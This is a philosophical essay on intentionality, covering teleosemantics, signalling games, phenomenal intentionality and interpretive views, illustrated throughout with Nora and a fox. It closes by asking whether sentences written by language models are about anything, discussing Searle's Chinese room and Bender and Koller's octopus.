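The comparison is only partly convincing. Water's chemical make-up explains how it behaves now, whereas the copy of Nora behaves exactly as Nora does without sharing her history. History supplies the standard for getting things right or wrong. Biologists use history this way when they count a failed kidney as a kidney, although it no longer does what kidneys do. Anyone who rejects the historical view therefore needs another source for that standard.

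Bence Nanay has proposed an account of functions that doesn't depend on history. On his view, a part has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so the copy's states could be about things from the start. Critics have attacked this account, and most teleosemantic philosophers haven't adopted it. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023) still calls the historical view "standard", and lists Millikan, Neander and Shea among those who hold it. On Shea's version, though, the copy wouldn't have to wait for evolution, because learning and surviving would soon begin to give her states functions, and the states would then be about things.

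### Two thoughts of one fox

A signal can carry information about one thing without carrying information about another that usually goes with it. A compass carries information about north but not about polar bears, because no law requires polar bears to live there. But where a law connects two things, a signal that carries information about one also carries information about the other. An instrument that shows an electric current between two points also shows a difference in voltage, though someone can believe that there is a current without having heard of voltage.

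Fodor objected that functions are too coarse in the same way. Every figure with three angles has three straight sides, and Fodor assumed that every animal with a heart has a kidney. A person can think of something under one description in a pair without thinking of it under the other, but a response that was useful when one description applied was equally useful when the other did.

Hearts and kidneys have different effects, so a system can respond to one and not the other, and selection can preserve that response. Being three-angled and being three-sided are a harder case because they may have exactly the same effects. If they do, a teleosemantic philosopher can say that they are a single property and that the two thoughts differ because one contains the concept of an angle and the other the concept of a side.

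The same answer would apply to Nora. Her thought of the fox and her thought of the hen-killer are about the same animal but are made up of different concepts. This answer is reasonable, but it shows a limit of teleosemantics. Most teleosemantic philosophers try to explain which object a thought is about, not how the thought presents it. Twardowski would say that they have explained the thought's object and left its content to be explained in some other way.

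Frances Egan, in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, thinks that neither information nor functions are enough to pick out contents as fine-grained and determinate as those we take thoughts to have. *From indeterminacy to normativity* (2025) traces the difficulty back to Quine, who undermined the idea of fixed meanings without explaining how content could be specific enough for people to communicate. This can matter a good deal for a hearer. If Nora's brother says that the hen-killer is back, and she doesn't know that the hen-killer is the fox, a theory that specifies only which animal her thought is about doesn't explain why she hasn't realised that he is talking about the fox.

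## Can a signal acquire an object without anyone first understanding it?

Millikan's account of the beaver's splash assumes that beavers already have the habit of slapping the water and diving. How such a habit could have begun is especially puzzling for words, because people would already need a language to discuss what "fox" would mean. The first words therefore can't have come from a discussion.

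The philosopher David Lewis addressed this problem in *Convention* (1969). According to Planer and Godfrey-Smith's *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (2020), he wanted to defend the idea of conventions of meaning against Quine's attack. Lewis started from simple cases, such as the lantern code of the American revolutionary Paul Revere, "one if by land, two if by sea".

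Lewis described a game for two players in which the signals have no meaning at the start. The sender sees which of several states the world is in but can only send a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and then acts. In the simplest version, each state has one right act, and both players gain if the receiver performs it.

Suppose Nora's brother watches the yard from upstairs while Nora stands by the henhouse. He can ring a bell or blow a whistle, and she can shut the hens in or leave them out. If he rings for a fox and whistles otherwise, and she shuts the hens in only when she hears the bell, they always succeed. They would do equally well with the bell and the whistle swapped, so the code is conventional. Once they have either code, neither can gain by changing their own part alone.

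Lewis assumed that the players choose rationally and know this about each other. His version therefore explains how people who can already think might maintain a code. The American philosopher Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, so nobody in the game has to understand anything.

### A code made by adding balls

In one version of the game, the players learn by drawing balls from urns. Nora's brother has one urn for evenings with a fox and another for evenings without one. Each starts with a ball marked "bell" and a ball marked "whistle". Nora has an urn for each signal, which starts with a ball marked "shut" and a ball marked "leave". Each evening he draws a ball from the urn for the state he sees and sends the signal marked on it. She draws from the urn for the signal she hears and takes the action marked on her ball. Both put their balls back.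 If she did the right thing, each of them adds another ball of the kind they drew to the same urn. Otherwise, the urns stay as they were.

Suppose that on the first evening with a fox he happens to draw "bell" and she happens to draw "shut". This success makes the same outcome more likely when the next fox comes. His fox urn now has two "bell" balls and one "whistle" ball, so he will ring with probability 2/3, and if he rings, she will shut the hens in with probability 2/3.

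Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that if the two states are equally likely, the players' rate of success approaches 100 per cent with probability 1. The players are equally likely to settle on either of the two codes. At some equilibrium mixes of balls the signals carry no information, but these mixes are unstable, and the random draws eventually move the players away from them. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) note in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that the players needn't know they are communicating.

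Selection can have the same result. In the model in *Signals* (Skyrms 2008), a strategy spreads through a large population if it earns more than average and declines if it earns less. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, almost every starting mixture of strategies leads to one of the two codes.

### When no code emerges

In 1996 Skyrms called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty", but he later reviewed the evidence in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* and wrote, "I was wrong." A population can settle into ignoring signals if one state is much more common than the other. Suppose no fox comes on 90 per cent of evenings, half the senders always ring and the other half always whistle. Receivers who always leave the hens out are right 90 per cent of the time. A receiver who starts acting on the signals is right only half the time, so selection works against her.

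Mutation helps because it keeps reintroducing senders and receivers who use a code. According to Skyrms, if both mutate at the same low rate, signalling still nearly always evolves as long as the more common state has a probability below about 0.78 or 0.79. *Some dynamics of signaling games*, a survey by Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, counts equal mutation rates as favourable without mentioning this limit. The calculation assumes that success is worth the same in both states, but Skyrms adds that high stakes can make up for rarity, as with predators. If a fox comes on 20 per cent of evenings, but shutting the hens in on those evenings matters three times as much as acting correctly on the others, the states have weights of 0.6 and 0.8. These are about 43 and 57 per cent of the total, well within the range where signalling nearly always evolves.

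With three or more states, a population can get stuck with a poor code even if all the states are equally likely. The sender may use one signal for two states and the other two signals for the third. The players then succeed two-thirds of the time. A few mutants with a better code do worse than everyone else because they mostly meet players who don't share it. In simulations without mutation, populations ended up with such codes 4.7 per cent of the time, but with a little mutation they always reached a nearly perfect code.

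Learning from urns has the same weakness. Hu and colleagues proved that with more states or signals, the players may settle permanently on a code with synonyms and ambiguous signals. For example, with four states and four signals, one state may get two signals while two others share one, so the players are right only three times in four.

All these results assume that the players want the same thing. If their interests are completely opposed, no stable code is possible. If their interests are mixed, they can still signal successfully, at least in small populations. Huttegger and colleagues describe a model in which a small population with rare mutations spends 57 per cent of its time signalling perfectly, although a sender could always gain by cheating.

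### How the bell changes the probabilities

Once the players have a code, we can ask what the bell is about. Dretske would have said that it carries the information that there is a fox only if it makes a fox certain. Skyrms asks instead how much a signal changes the probability of each state. For each state, he divides its probability given the signal by its probability beforehand and takes the logarithm to base 2:

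log₂ [P(state given signal) / P(state)]

The signal's content is a list of numbers, one for each state. A state gets +1 if the signal doubles its probability, −1 if it halves it, and 0 if it leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a fox comes on 20 evenings out of 100. Nora's brother always rings the bell when it comes. On the other 80 evenings, he rings it one time in eight, because he mistakes the neighbour's cat for a fox in the dusk. He therefore rings on 20 evenings with a fox and 10 without, so the probability of a fox, given the bell, is 20/30, or 2/3. He blows the whistle on the remaining 70 evenings, when there is never a fox.

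| | Before any signal | After the bell | Skyrms's entry for the bell | After the whistle | Skyrms's entry for the whistle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.2 | 2/3 | +1.74 | 0 | −∞ |
| No fox | 0.8 | 1/3 | −1.26 | 1 | +0.32 |

The bell raises the probability of a fox from 0.2 to 2/3, which is enough to change what Nora should do. Suppose that shutting the hens in gains 3 if there is a fox and loses 1 in wasted trouble if there isn't, while leaving them out gains nothing. Before any signal, shutting them in is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1, or −0.2 on average, so she should leave them out. After the bell, it is worth 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 1, or about 1.67, so she should shut them in. She should do so whenever the probability of a fox is above 1/4.

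Content in this sense doesn't depend on whether the signal is useful. If Nora always did the wrong thing, leaving the hens out at the bell and shutting them in at the whistle, the table would be the same. Skyrms says the information hasn't been successfully transmitted in such a case. He calls transmission perfect if the receiver acts as she would have if she had seen the state herself.

### When is a false alarm false?

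On ten evenings in a hundred, a cat sets off the bell. We would naturally call these alarms false, but nothing in Skyrms's list is false on those evenings. The list gives the bell's effect on the probabilities over all evenings, and a fox is more likely when the bell rings.

Skyrms does allow a signal to have the more familiar kind of content, which can be put into a sentence. A signal has this "propositional" content if it rules out some states completely, and the content is that one of the remaining states obtains. The whistle has the content that there is no fox. The bell doesn't rule anything out, so it has no propositional content. Such content can never be false because, as with Dretske's definition, a signal can't rule out a state in which the sender sometimes uses it. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, concludes that Skyrms's theory can't account for misrepresentation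 either.

Skyrms can say that the bell *misinforms* Nora when there is only a cat, because it raises the probability of a state that isn't the actual one. But a true signal can do that too. If her brother used the bell for both foxes and badgers, it would raise the probability of a fox even on an evening when he had seen a badger, though it would still be true that there was a fox or a badger.

*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) therefore adds a second kind of content, "functional content", which depends on what maintains the code. A signal has functional content only if some selection process, such as learning, keeps the players' strategies at an equilibrium and the receiver responds to the signal differently from at least one other. The content is then the state or states in which her response does better than the players could do without signals.

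The bell meets these conditions if the brother can't avoid his mistakes. If he could easily tell the cat from the fox, he and Nora would do better if he rang less often, so the code wouldn't yet be at an equilibrium. Without signals, Nora does best by leaving the hens out, which earns the baseline payoff of 0. When she shuts them in at the bell, she earns 3 if there is a fox and −1 if there isn't. To get a state's entry, Shea and colleagues multiply its gain over the baseline by its probability given the signal, and they give states below the baseline 0. The fox's entry is therefore 3 × 2/3, or 2, and the other entry is 0. Scaling the entries to add up to 1 gives the bell's functional content, <1, 0>, or "fox". This content is false when the bell rings for the cat.

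Functional content also helps explain deception. In an example that Shea and colleagues adapt from research on animals, high-quality males always use a certain display, while low-quality males use it only some of the time. Females mate with some of the males that display, because mating with high-quality ones benefits them. The display doesn't rule out either kind of male, so it has no propositional content on Skyrms's measure. Its functional content is "high-quality male", because both sides do better than the baseline only when the male is high-quality. A low-quality male's display is therefore false, and if a female accepts him, he has deceived her.

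The formula gives odd results for the whistle. Leaving the hens out at the whistle earns the baseline of 0, so the whistle has no functional content, although on Skyrms's measure it rules out a fox. Shea and colleagues would probably treat it as the absence of a signal, as they do in a similar case. But suppose foxes came every other evening. Without signals, it would be best to shut the hens in every time, which would earn 1 on average. The whistle would now save Nora from shutting them in needlessly. Yet leaving them out would still earn 0, which is below that average, so the formula would still give the whistle no content. Shea and colleagues say their treatment "still faces some problems", and the idea behind it is more convincing than this way of calculating it.

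Birch suggests another remedy, which is to take a signal's content from the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium where the sender uses a different signal for each state. At that equilibrium the brother would ring only for foxes, so the bell again means "fox" and can be false. Isaac (2018) holds that a list of probability ratios like Skyrms's captures a signal's complete significance. But the list is the same for a false alarm and a true one, so his view is hard to accept if we want to distinguish them.

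### A motor in Nora's place

Suppose a motor on the henhouse door replaces Nora and draws from her urns. The proofs about learning still apply, because they don't depend on her understanding anything. Once the players have a stable code, the bell has the functional content "fox", but the motor isn't thinking of a fox, and in Brentano's sense it intends nothing. Augustine defined a sign as a thing that brings something else to a mind, but here a signal seems to have an object without doing that.

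The model's defenders can accept this. Skyrms says the model covers signalling "where no plausible account of mental life is available", as with bacteria. Shea and colleagues say the contents they describe may be only "precursors to real semantic properties". Chisholm had also conceded that a dog's response to a bell might involve nothing intentional.

Skyrms would deny, however, that human understanding is wholly different. He writes that "all meaning is natural meaning" and describes thinking as signals moving around a very complicated network. The game can also include minds. The state that the sender sees may be what he wants to communicate, and the receiver's act may be to conclude that he wanted to communicate it. Grice's speaker and hearer would then be playing an advanced version of the same game. In some intermediate versions, the receiver must combine signals from two senders, or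 first asks the sender a question. Skyrms reports that simple learners master several such networks in simulations.

Additions like these narrow the gap. In the basic game each state has one right act, so nothing determines whether the bell means "There is a fox" or "Shut the hens in." But when Nora's brother tells her about the fox, she can shut the hens in, fetch her camera or decide that he is joking. The two cases differ in degree. The more ways a receiver can use one signal, depending on its other information, the more reason we have to treat the signal as a report rather than an order.

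It is less clear that more complicated networks would explain how Nora thinks of the fox. We labelled one of the brother's urns "fox", but the balls would have piled up the same way if we had labelled it "killer of the hens". The label comes from whoever sets up the model, so the game, like theories based on functions, leaves out how Nora thinks of the fox.

Even if we treat her conclusion as the receiver's act, the game would explain only why the bell leads her to conclude that there is a fox, not what makes her conclusion about a fox. Skyrms could follow Millikan and treat the conclusion as a further signal inside her brain, but he would then face Chisholm's problem about Jones too.

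Skyrms may still be right that understanding developed gradually, as it seems to in children. A toddler who points when she hears "fox" will in a few years enjoy jokes about foxes, and nobody could name the day she began to understand the word. But a gradual change can produce something that wasn't there at the start, so even an unbroken series of cases from the motor to Nora wouldn't show that the motor understands the bell a little.

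## Does directedness require consciousness, or only an interpreter?

On Nora's map of the village, a blue line stands for the river. The same line could have marked a bus route. It stands for the river because the mapmaker drew it for that purpose and readers take it that way. Philosophers say that the map has *derived* intentionality, meaning that its directedness comes from the people who make and use it. One could say the same of the motor on the henhouse door, which Nora's family installed because they were thinking about foxes.

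When Nora looks at the line on her map and thinks of the river, her thought doesn't seem to need a reader. If it did, the reader's thought would need another reader, and so on without end. So it seems that some things must be directed at objects without getting their directedness from anyone else. Philosophers call this *original* intentionality. Some try to explain it in terms of causes and functions, and others begin with conscious experience. A third group begins with interpretation, and some of them doubt that Nora differs from her map as much as she seems to.

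### What Nora believes in her sleep

Searle, whose Chinese room argument was meant to show that a computer could process sentences without understanding them, tied original intentionality to consciousness. But he didn't go as far as Brentano, who rejected unconscious mental acts altogether. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, Searle (1990) held that an unconscious state is intentional only if it is accessible, in principle, to consciousness. He called this the Connection Principle. For example, Nora still believes there is a fox in the yard when she is asleep, and Searle could count this as a belief because she would consciously think so if someone woke her and asked.

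Searle's argument relies on what he called "aspectual shape". Nora's belief presents the animal as a fox, not as the killer of the hens, and it would be a different belief if it presented the animal differently. Searle held that facts about neurons or behaviour cannot determine the aspect under which someone thinks of a thing, but that consciousness can. He concluded that an unconscious state has an aspect only because it can give rise to a conscious thought that has one.

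If Searle was right, psychologists shouldn't explain behaviour by unconscious rules that nobody could ever bring to mind. He compared such explanations to the pre-Darwinian idea that a plant turns its leaves because it wants light. A biologist now describes the mechanism that turns the leaves and adds that turning them helps the plant survive. Searle wanted psychologists to replace unconscious rules with the same kind of explanation.

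Much depends on what "in principle" means. Searle described people whose desire for water can never become conscious because something in their brains blocks it. As the American philosopher Ned Block read him, this is still a desire because the same brain state makes other people conscious of wanting water. Block replied with an example from pronunciation. Many English speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". If you tell them that to "bling" is to look under tables, and ask what to call someone who does it, they say "blinger" without the hard "g". They seem to be following a rule, though few could state it. If other people had the same brain state and were aware of using the rule, then by Searle's reasoning ordinary speakers would have the rule too, with something merely blocking their awareness of it. His principle would then no longer exclude the rules he objected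 to.

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything but potential consciousness to distinguish original intentionality from the imitation kind. Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, finds a conflict between Searle's argument and the idea that unconscious states cause things. Suppose Nora latches the henhouse door while chatting to her brother, without thinking about the fox. We would naturally say that her belief about the fox made her do it. But if only conscious states really have aspects, the state that moved her hand didn't yet present anything as a fox.

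### The news in French

According to *Consciousness and Intentionality* (Mendelovici and Bourget, 2022), philosophers in recent decades widely assumed that aboutness and conscious experience were independent of each other. Supporters of the phenomenal intentionality theory reject this. They hold that some states are about things just because of their phenomenal character, or what it is like to be in them, and that all other intentional states get their directedness at least partly from these (*Phenomenal Intentionality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016).

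The American philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that someone who looks at a red pen on a table sees the red as belonging to the pen, and the pen as lying at a certain distance, perhaps with a chair behind it. On their view, the person doesn't first experience a patch of red and then have to interpret it. They said that thinking has a character of its own too. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be about going to see relatives or having them to stay, and they invited readers to notice that the experience changes with the meaning even if the words sound the same.

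Brian Loar, whose example of two men on the train showed that a hearer can think of the right person by luck, also held a version of the theory. Bourget (2019), in *Relational vs adverbial conceptions of phenomenal intentionality*, counts him among the most influential critics of attempts to explain intentionality without the first-person perspective. Loar considered a brain in a vat that is an exact copy of a normal person's brain and receives the same stimulation from a computer. Such a copy of Nora's brain would never have been near a fox, but it would seem to itself to see one, just as Nora does. Loar concluded that experience makes a thought purport to refer to something, while relations to the surroundings determine what, if anything, it does refer to. Taieb found a similar distinction in Brentano, between being about something and referring to something.

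Several examples in this debate concern hearers. Galen Strawson, a British philosopher, compared a French speaker and an English speaker listening to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but only the French speaker understands them, and their experiences differ. Kriegel went further and imagined two languages that share their sounds, so that the same broadcast is a report of a distant war in one and a bedtime story in the other. Both audiences understand what they hear, so a general feeling of understanding can't explain the difference between their experiences.

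Mental images and emotions might explain it, though, since a war report is likely to bring grim pictures to mind. Robert Wilson tried the experiment on himself. He thought that George Bush was president and noticed images and sounds from a televised speech. Then he doodled, wandered around the room and had the same thought again without those images or sounds. If he was right, one thought can come with very different experiences. A supporter of the theory can accept this if each experience is enough to give the thought its object. But it is then hard to say what the second experience contributed, since Wilson noticed nothing in it related to Bush.

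The philosopher Angela Mendelovici agrees that the experience of thinking is thin. She concludes that thoughts, strictly speaking, have less content than we suppose, and that much of what we attribute to them is only derived representation.

### Foxes, fox parts and "quus"

Supporters of the theory also use Quine's puzzle about rabbits and their attached parts. A Martian who knew every physical fact about Nora and her surroundings couldn't tell from those facts whether she was thinking of a fox or of attached fox parts. Yet she is definitely thinking of a fox. Horgan, Tienson and George Graham argued that thinking of the whole animal is a different experience from thinking of its parts, so experience determines which one she has in mind.

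The American philosopher Saul Kripke described a similar problem about arithmetic in 1982. He defined "quus" to give the same results as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise to give 5. If someone has only added numbers below 57, all her answers fit both "plus" and "quus". Kripke asked what makes it true that she meant plus.

Adam Pautz, an American philosopher who holds a version of the phenomenal theory, objects to arguments of this kind. Their premise is that the physical facts don't determine what Nora is thinking of. If her experience does determine it, then the physical facts can't determine her experience either, and experience must be something beyond the physical world. So someone who believes that experience is physical can't use these arguments.

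The arithmetic case raises a further difficulty. Kripke considered whether a special feeling, like a headache, could make someone mean plus. Even if you always had a particular headache when you thought of the plus sign, you couldn't tell from it whether the answer to 68 plus 57 is 125 or 5. One could answer that the experience of meaning plus is unlike a headache because it presents addition to the thinker, but this describes the experience by what it is about, which is what the experience was supposed to explain. The argument works better for the fox, because Nora sees a fox as one whole animal without having to calculate anything.

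### Asleep, or known only by name

The sleeping Nora is a difficulty for these theories too. Strawson and Mendelovici deny that her belief about the fox is, strictly, about anything while she sleeps. On their view, she is only disposed to have certain conscious thoughts. In Searle's version, the belief is about whatever those thoughts would be about, but the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a kind of case that this doesn't fit. Suppose a man sincerely judges, whenever the question comes up, that women are as capable as men, but consistently treats them as if they weren't. We would say he unconsciously believes they are less capable, although none of the conscious thoughts he is disposed to have on the subject would express that belief.

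Kriegel instead holds that an unconscious state is about whatever a perfectly rational interpreter would say it was about if she knew all the facts about the person's experience and behaviour. This gives the right result for the man. But it explains unconscious belief by interpretation, and requires consciousness only in the person's experiences and in the imagined interpreter.

Names cause a different problem. Suppose Nora's brother says, "Rusty is back," and Nora has never heard of Rusty. She can wonder who Rusty is, so she is already thinking about Rusty. Now suppose someone on a distant planet has always had experiences exactly like Nora's. She hears the same words from her own brother, who means a different animal. The two hearers have had exactly the same kinds of experience, but they are thinking about different animals.

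The philosopher Katalin Farkas would say that their thoughts have the same content and that only the circumstances determine which animal makes each thought true. Loar, Horgan and Tienson gave such thoughts two contents. The first might be something like "whoever people around here call Rusty", and the second depends on both the first and the surroundings. Either answer is workable, but in both the surroundings determine which animal is relevant. Hearers constantly depend on this, because people talk about many things their hearers have never encountered.

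Critics also say that experience is at least as hard to explain as aboutness, so the theory replaces one mystery with another. Woodward replies on behalf of the theory that causal relations alone, however many, can't make anything be about anything, whereas an experience of red seems by itself to present red to whoever has it. The theory also lets Kriegel say what makes Nora a fox-thinker rather than a hen-thinker, which his reading of Brentano left open. The difference is what it is like to be her when she has a fox in mind. If that is right, the theory makes some progress by reducing two puzzles to one, but it doesn't tell us why a particular process in her brain should be an experience of a fox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone might explain experience by its causal links with the surroundings, in which case both kinds of theory would be true.

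### A coin detector in Panama

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett approached intentionality from the observer's point of view. To predict a chess computer's next move, we can assume that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will do what makes sense. This is much easier than studying its circuits, which is rarely practical. Dennett called making such assumptions taking the "intentional stance", and he held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour in this way. The neighbour takes the same stance in predicting that Nora will let the hens out when she thinks the fox has gone.

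Critics objected that adopting a stance is optional, whereas nobody can decide whether Nora has beliefs. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett calls some of this criticism intemperate. Dennett's position does allow an answer, since the neighbour can choose whether to treat Nora as a believer but not whether his predictions come true.

In an essay he circulated in 1986, Dennett tested his view on the part of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. He called this part a "two-bitser", after the slang for a quarter. A quarter puts the device into a state we can call Q. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, and we call that a mistake only because the device's makers and owners want it to detect quarters.

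Suppose someone ships the device to Panama without changing anything inside it. American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so the device can't tell the two coins apart. If a Panamanian drinks company picked it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, then Q means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and a US quarter now counts as a slug. If the device came to Panama by accident, its first Q there means nothing, at least until someone puts the device to use.

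Jerry Fodor told Dennett that such machines were irrelevant because they have only derived intentionality. Dennett thought the same lesson applied to people. In a variant of his horse example, Nora wakes up on a planet where a different species looks so much like foxes that only a trained biologist could tell them apart. She looks out of the window and thinks, "There's a fox." Her thought could be interpreted as a false one about foxes or a true one about the local animals. Fodor, Searle and many others would expect one interpretation to be correct even if nobody could find out which. Dennett held that if two interpretations fit equally well, no further fact decides between them.

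He also imagined people who use the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in their marshes. The gas has always been methane. When visitors show them acetylene, they call that "glug" too. They are wrong if "glug" meant only methane, but not if it covered any gas of this general sort. They know no chemistry, and plausibly there was never a fact about which it meant. Their experience doesn't seem to settle the question either, which counts against the claim that experience always settles what a thought is about. It doesn't follow that every thought is so unsettled, and few people will believe that there is no fact about whether Nora has a whole fox in mind.

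### Did natural selection lend us our thoughts?

Dennett then argued that human intentionality is itself derived. He imagined a woman who wants to see the year 2401 and hibernates inside a robot that has to keep her alive until then. For four centuries, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with rival robots without her help. It will form plans that she never thought of, and some may work against her. If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, then this robot's intentionality is also derived, however cleverly it behaves.

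But according to the biologist Richard Dawkins, people are "survival machines" that natural selection built to carry genes into the future. Dennett concluded that we are in the robot's position, and that our thoughts get their directedness from natural selection, just as the robot's states get theirs from its designer.

The obvious reply is that natural selection doesn't interpret anything. The blue line on the map is about the river because people who were already thinking about the river used it that way. Natural selection has no thoughts about foxes to pass on to Nora. Dennett agreed that it represents nothing and has no foresight. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, he discussed a nineteenth-century critic who complained that, according to Darwin, something can make a perfect machine without knowing how, which Dennett thought was exactly what Darwin had discovered.

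So "derived" has two meanings here. The map's directedness is derived because people lend it to the map. Nora's is derived only in the sense that her ability to think has a history, as does her eyesight, which nobody would call borrowed.

Dennett pointed out that natural selection resembles a mind in that it favours things under some descriptions and not others. It favours hearts as pumps, for example, and not as noisemakers. But explanations that involve no mind can also depend on descriptions, as with the fox's heart and kidney, so this resemblance isn't enough to make selection an interpreter.

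Dennett's opponents still need to explain why a human designer should prevent the robot's states from having original intentionality if Nora's thoughts can have it even though natural selection designed her brain. Dretske conceded part of Dennett's point in a letter to him. He thought an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning from its surroundings, but couldn't have any when it was first built.

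### Being answerable for what one says

The American philosopher Robert Brandom also explained intentionality by how people treat one another, but he thought that explaining it by prediction left out responsibility. His main work on the subject, *Making It Explicit* (1994), develops Sellars's idea that words get their meaning from rules. A parrot trained to squawk "Fox!" whenever a fox appears might be as reliable as Nora. But when Nora says there is a fox in the yard, she commits herself to accepting that there is an animal in the yard, and she can't go on to say that the yard is empty. If her brother asks how she knows, she owes him a reason. Each of them keeps track of what the other is committed to and entitled to claim.

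For Brandom, Nora's words and beliefs are about foxes because of their place in this practice of giving and asking for reasons. The threatened regress of readers ends with people who interpret one another. The community as a whole has original intentionality because it doesn't get its intentionality from anyone outside it, while each member's intentionality depends on the other members.

Treating someone as committed sounds like having a thought about her, which would make the account circular. Brandom answers that it starts as a way of acting. For example, people may stop relying on someone who can't back up what she says. Like Sellars, he still has to explain how such habits become rules. Another worry about views of this kind, raised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, is that if each concept depends on its links with the others, any new belief might change them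 all. Nora might then never have the same thought twice or share one with her brother.

Brandom's standard is also demanding. A dog expecting its dinner doesn't owe anyone reasons, so its expectation isn't about food in his full sense. That conclusion may be acceptable for a dog, but it is harder to accept for a two-year-old who hears "fox" and runs to the window.

### Words in the other ear

These views differ most over hearers who take something in without noticing it. Block mentions a 1973 experiment by James Lackner and Merrill Garrett in which people heard different speech in each ear and attended to only one ear. They could report little about the speech in the other ear beyond such things as whether the voice was a man's or a woman's, but its content influenced how they understood ambiguous sentences in the ear they were attending to.

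Suppose Nora listens to her brother in one ear and ignores a voice in the other, which mentions a fox. By Searle's principle, whether she understood the remark depends on whether the state it produced could in principle become conscious. Horgan and Tienson would look for an experience of understanding, either at the time or in the states connected to this one. Block would object that nobody knows there was no such experience, because Nora can report only what reaches the parts of her mind that produce reports. Dennett could say that she understood a little, since assuming she took in the word helps to predict how she will interpret the next sentence. Brandom would say that she didn't understand, because she couldn't say what followed from the remark or what would count against it.

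When her brother simply tells her about the fox, Nora meets all these requirements. The copy of her made by lightning seems to meet them too, although on Millikan's theory the copy understands nothing. If the copy has Nora's experiences, she meets Horgan and Tienson's requirement. She is as predictable as Nora from the start, and she can answer Nora's brother's questions as soon as he asks them.

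Supporters of the phenomenal theory have recently paid more attention to understanding. In a 2017 paper, David Bourget considered someone who has never seen any colour and accepts on other people's word that ripe tomatoes are red. She has a true belief but doesn't fully grasp it. Bourget argued that this is because she lacks the relevant experience, and that being able to draw the right inferences doesn't make up for it. He defended a phenomenal theory of understanding again in a 2025 chapter. Brandom could correctly reply that she understands "red" well enough to be held to what she says, but she still seems to be missing something her informants have.

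The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, revised in May 2026, reports that philosophers increasingly regard the phenomenal theory as one of the main approaches to intentionality. The theory's supporters still disagree about how much experience there is in thinking. Sam Coleman ("The Quality of Unconscious Thought", 2025) is among those who hold that some states may have an experiential character we are unaware of. If he is right, Nora may have had an experience of understanding the voice in her other ear, and we couldn't find out by asking her.

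## Do the sentences a language model writes have an intentional object?

Suppose Nora asks a chatbot whether her hens are safe, and it replies, "A fox can climb a two-metre fence." She reads the sentence and thinks of foxes. Chatbots run on language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next piece and repeatedly adjusted when the prediction is wrong. Developers then usually train the models further on people's ratings of the models' answers.

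A mapmaker chose the blue line on Nora's map, but nobody chose the word "fox" in the chatbot's reply in order to tell Nora something. So it is less clear what makes the reply about foxes, or whether it is about them at all.

### The room and the octopus

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle imagined being locked in a room with a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese, but the book tells him which Chinese characters to hand out when people pass other characters in. The people outside are passing in stories and questions about the stories, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle said he still wouldn't understand a word of the stories. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because a computer running a program does only what he does in the room.

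Defenders of artificial intelligence replied that Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rule book, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But if someone asked him in Chinese whether he understood it, he would say yes, and if they asked in English, he would say no. It isn't obvious that we should believe only the English answer.

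Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that some of his characters would then come from the camera and others would move the robot's legs, but he wouldn't know that and would still only be matching shapes. He added that they had conceded his point by making understanding depend on causal connections with the world as well as on a program, a claim Millikan could readily accept.

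Searle's Chinese room argument is about whether he understands Chinese. It gives us no reason to deny that the replies he hands out are Chinese sentences about the people in the stories.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told a related story in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that person's place. The other islander doesn't notice the switch during small talk, but then she reports that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

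Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intentions people use them to convey, which are usually about something outside language. They argued that nobody can learn this relation from expressions alone, and the octopus in their thought experiment has encountered nothing else. When its replies make sense, it is because the islander interprets them.

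Bender and Koller's argument assumes that the learner has only text. Searle's doesn't, since he meant it to apply to any program, even one that controls a robot. Many current models also train on images or sound, so the assumption isn't true of them. Chatbots also now give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so Bender and Koller's story was wrong about how much a system could learn to write. They could still be right about what such a system understands.

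In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) extends the older arguments to models that process images and sound. He cites studies in which these models rely too heavily on text and describe things that aren't there, and he concludes that any aboutness their output has comes from people. But the studies show that the models have limited contact with the world, not that they have none.

### Sita's bat

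In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue more generally that an expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models don't have these intentions. On their view, the chatbot's reply to Nora isn't about foxes or anything else.

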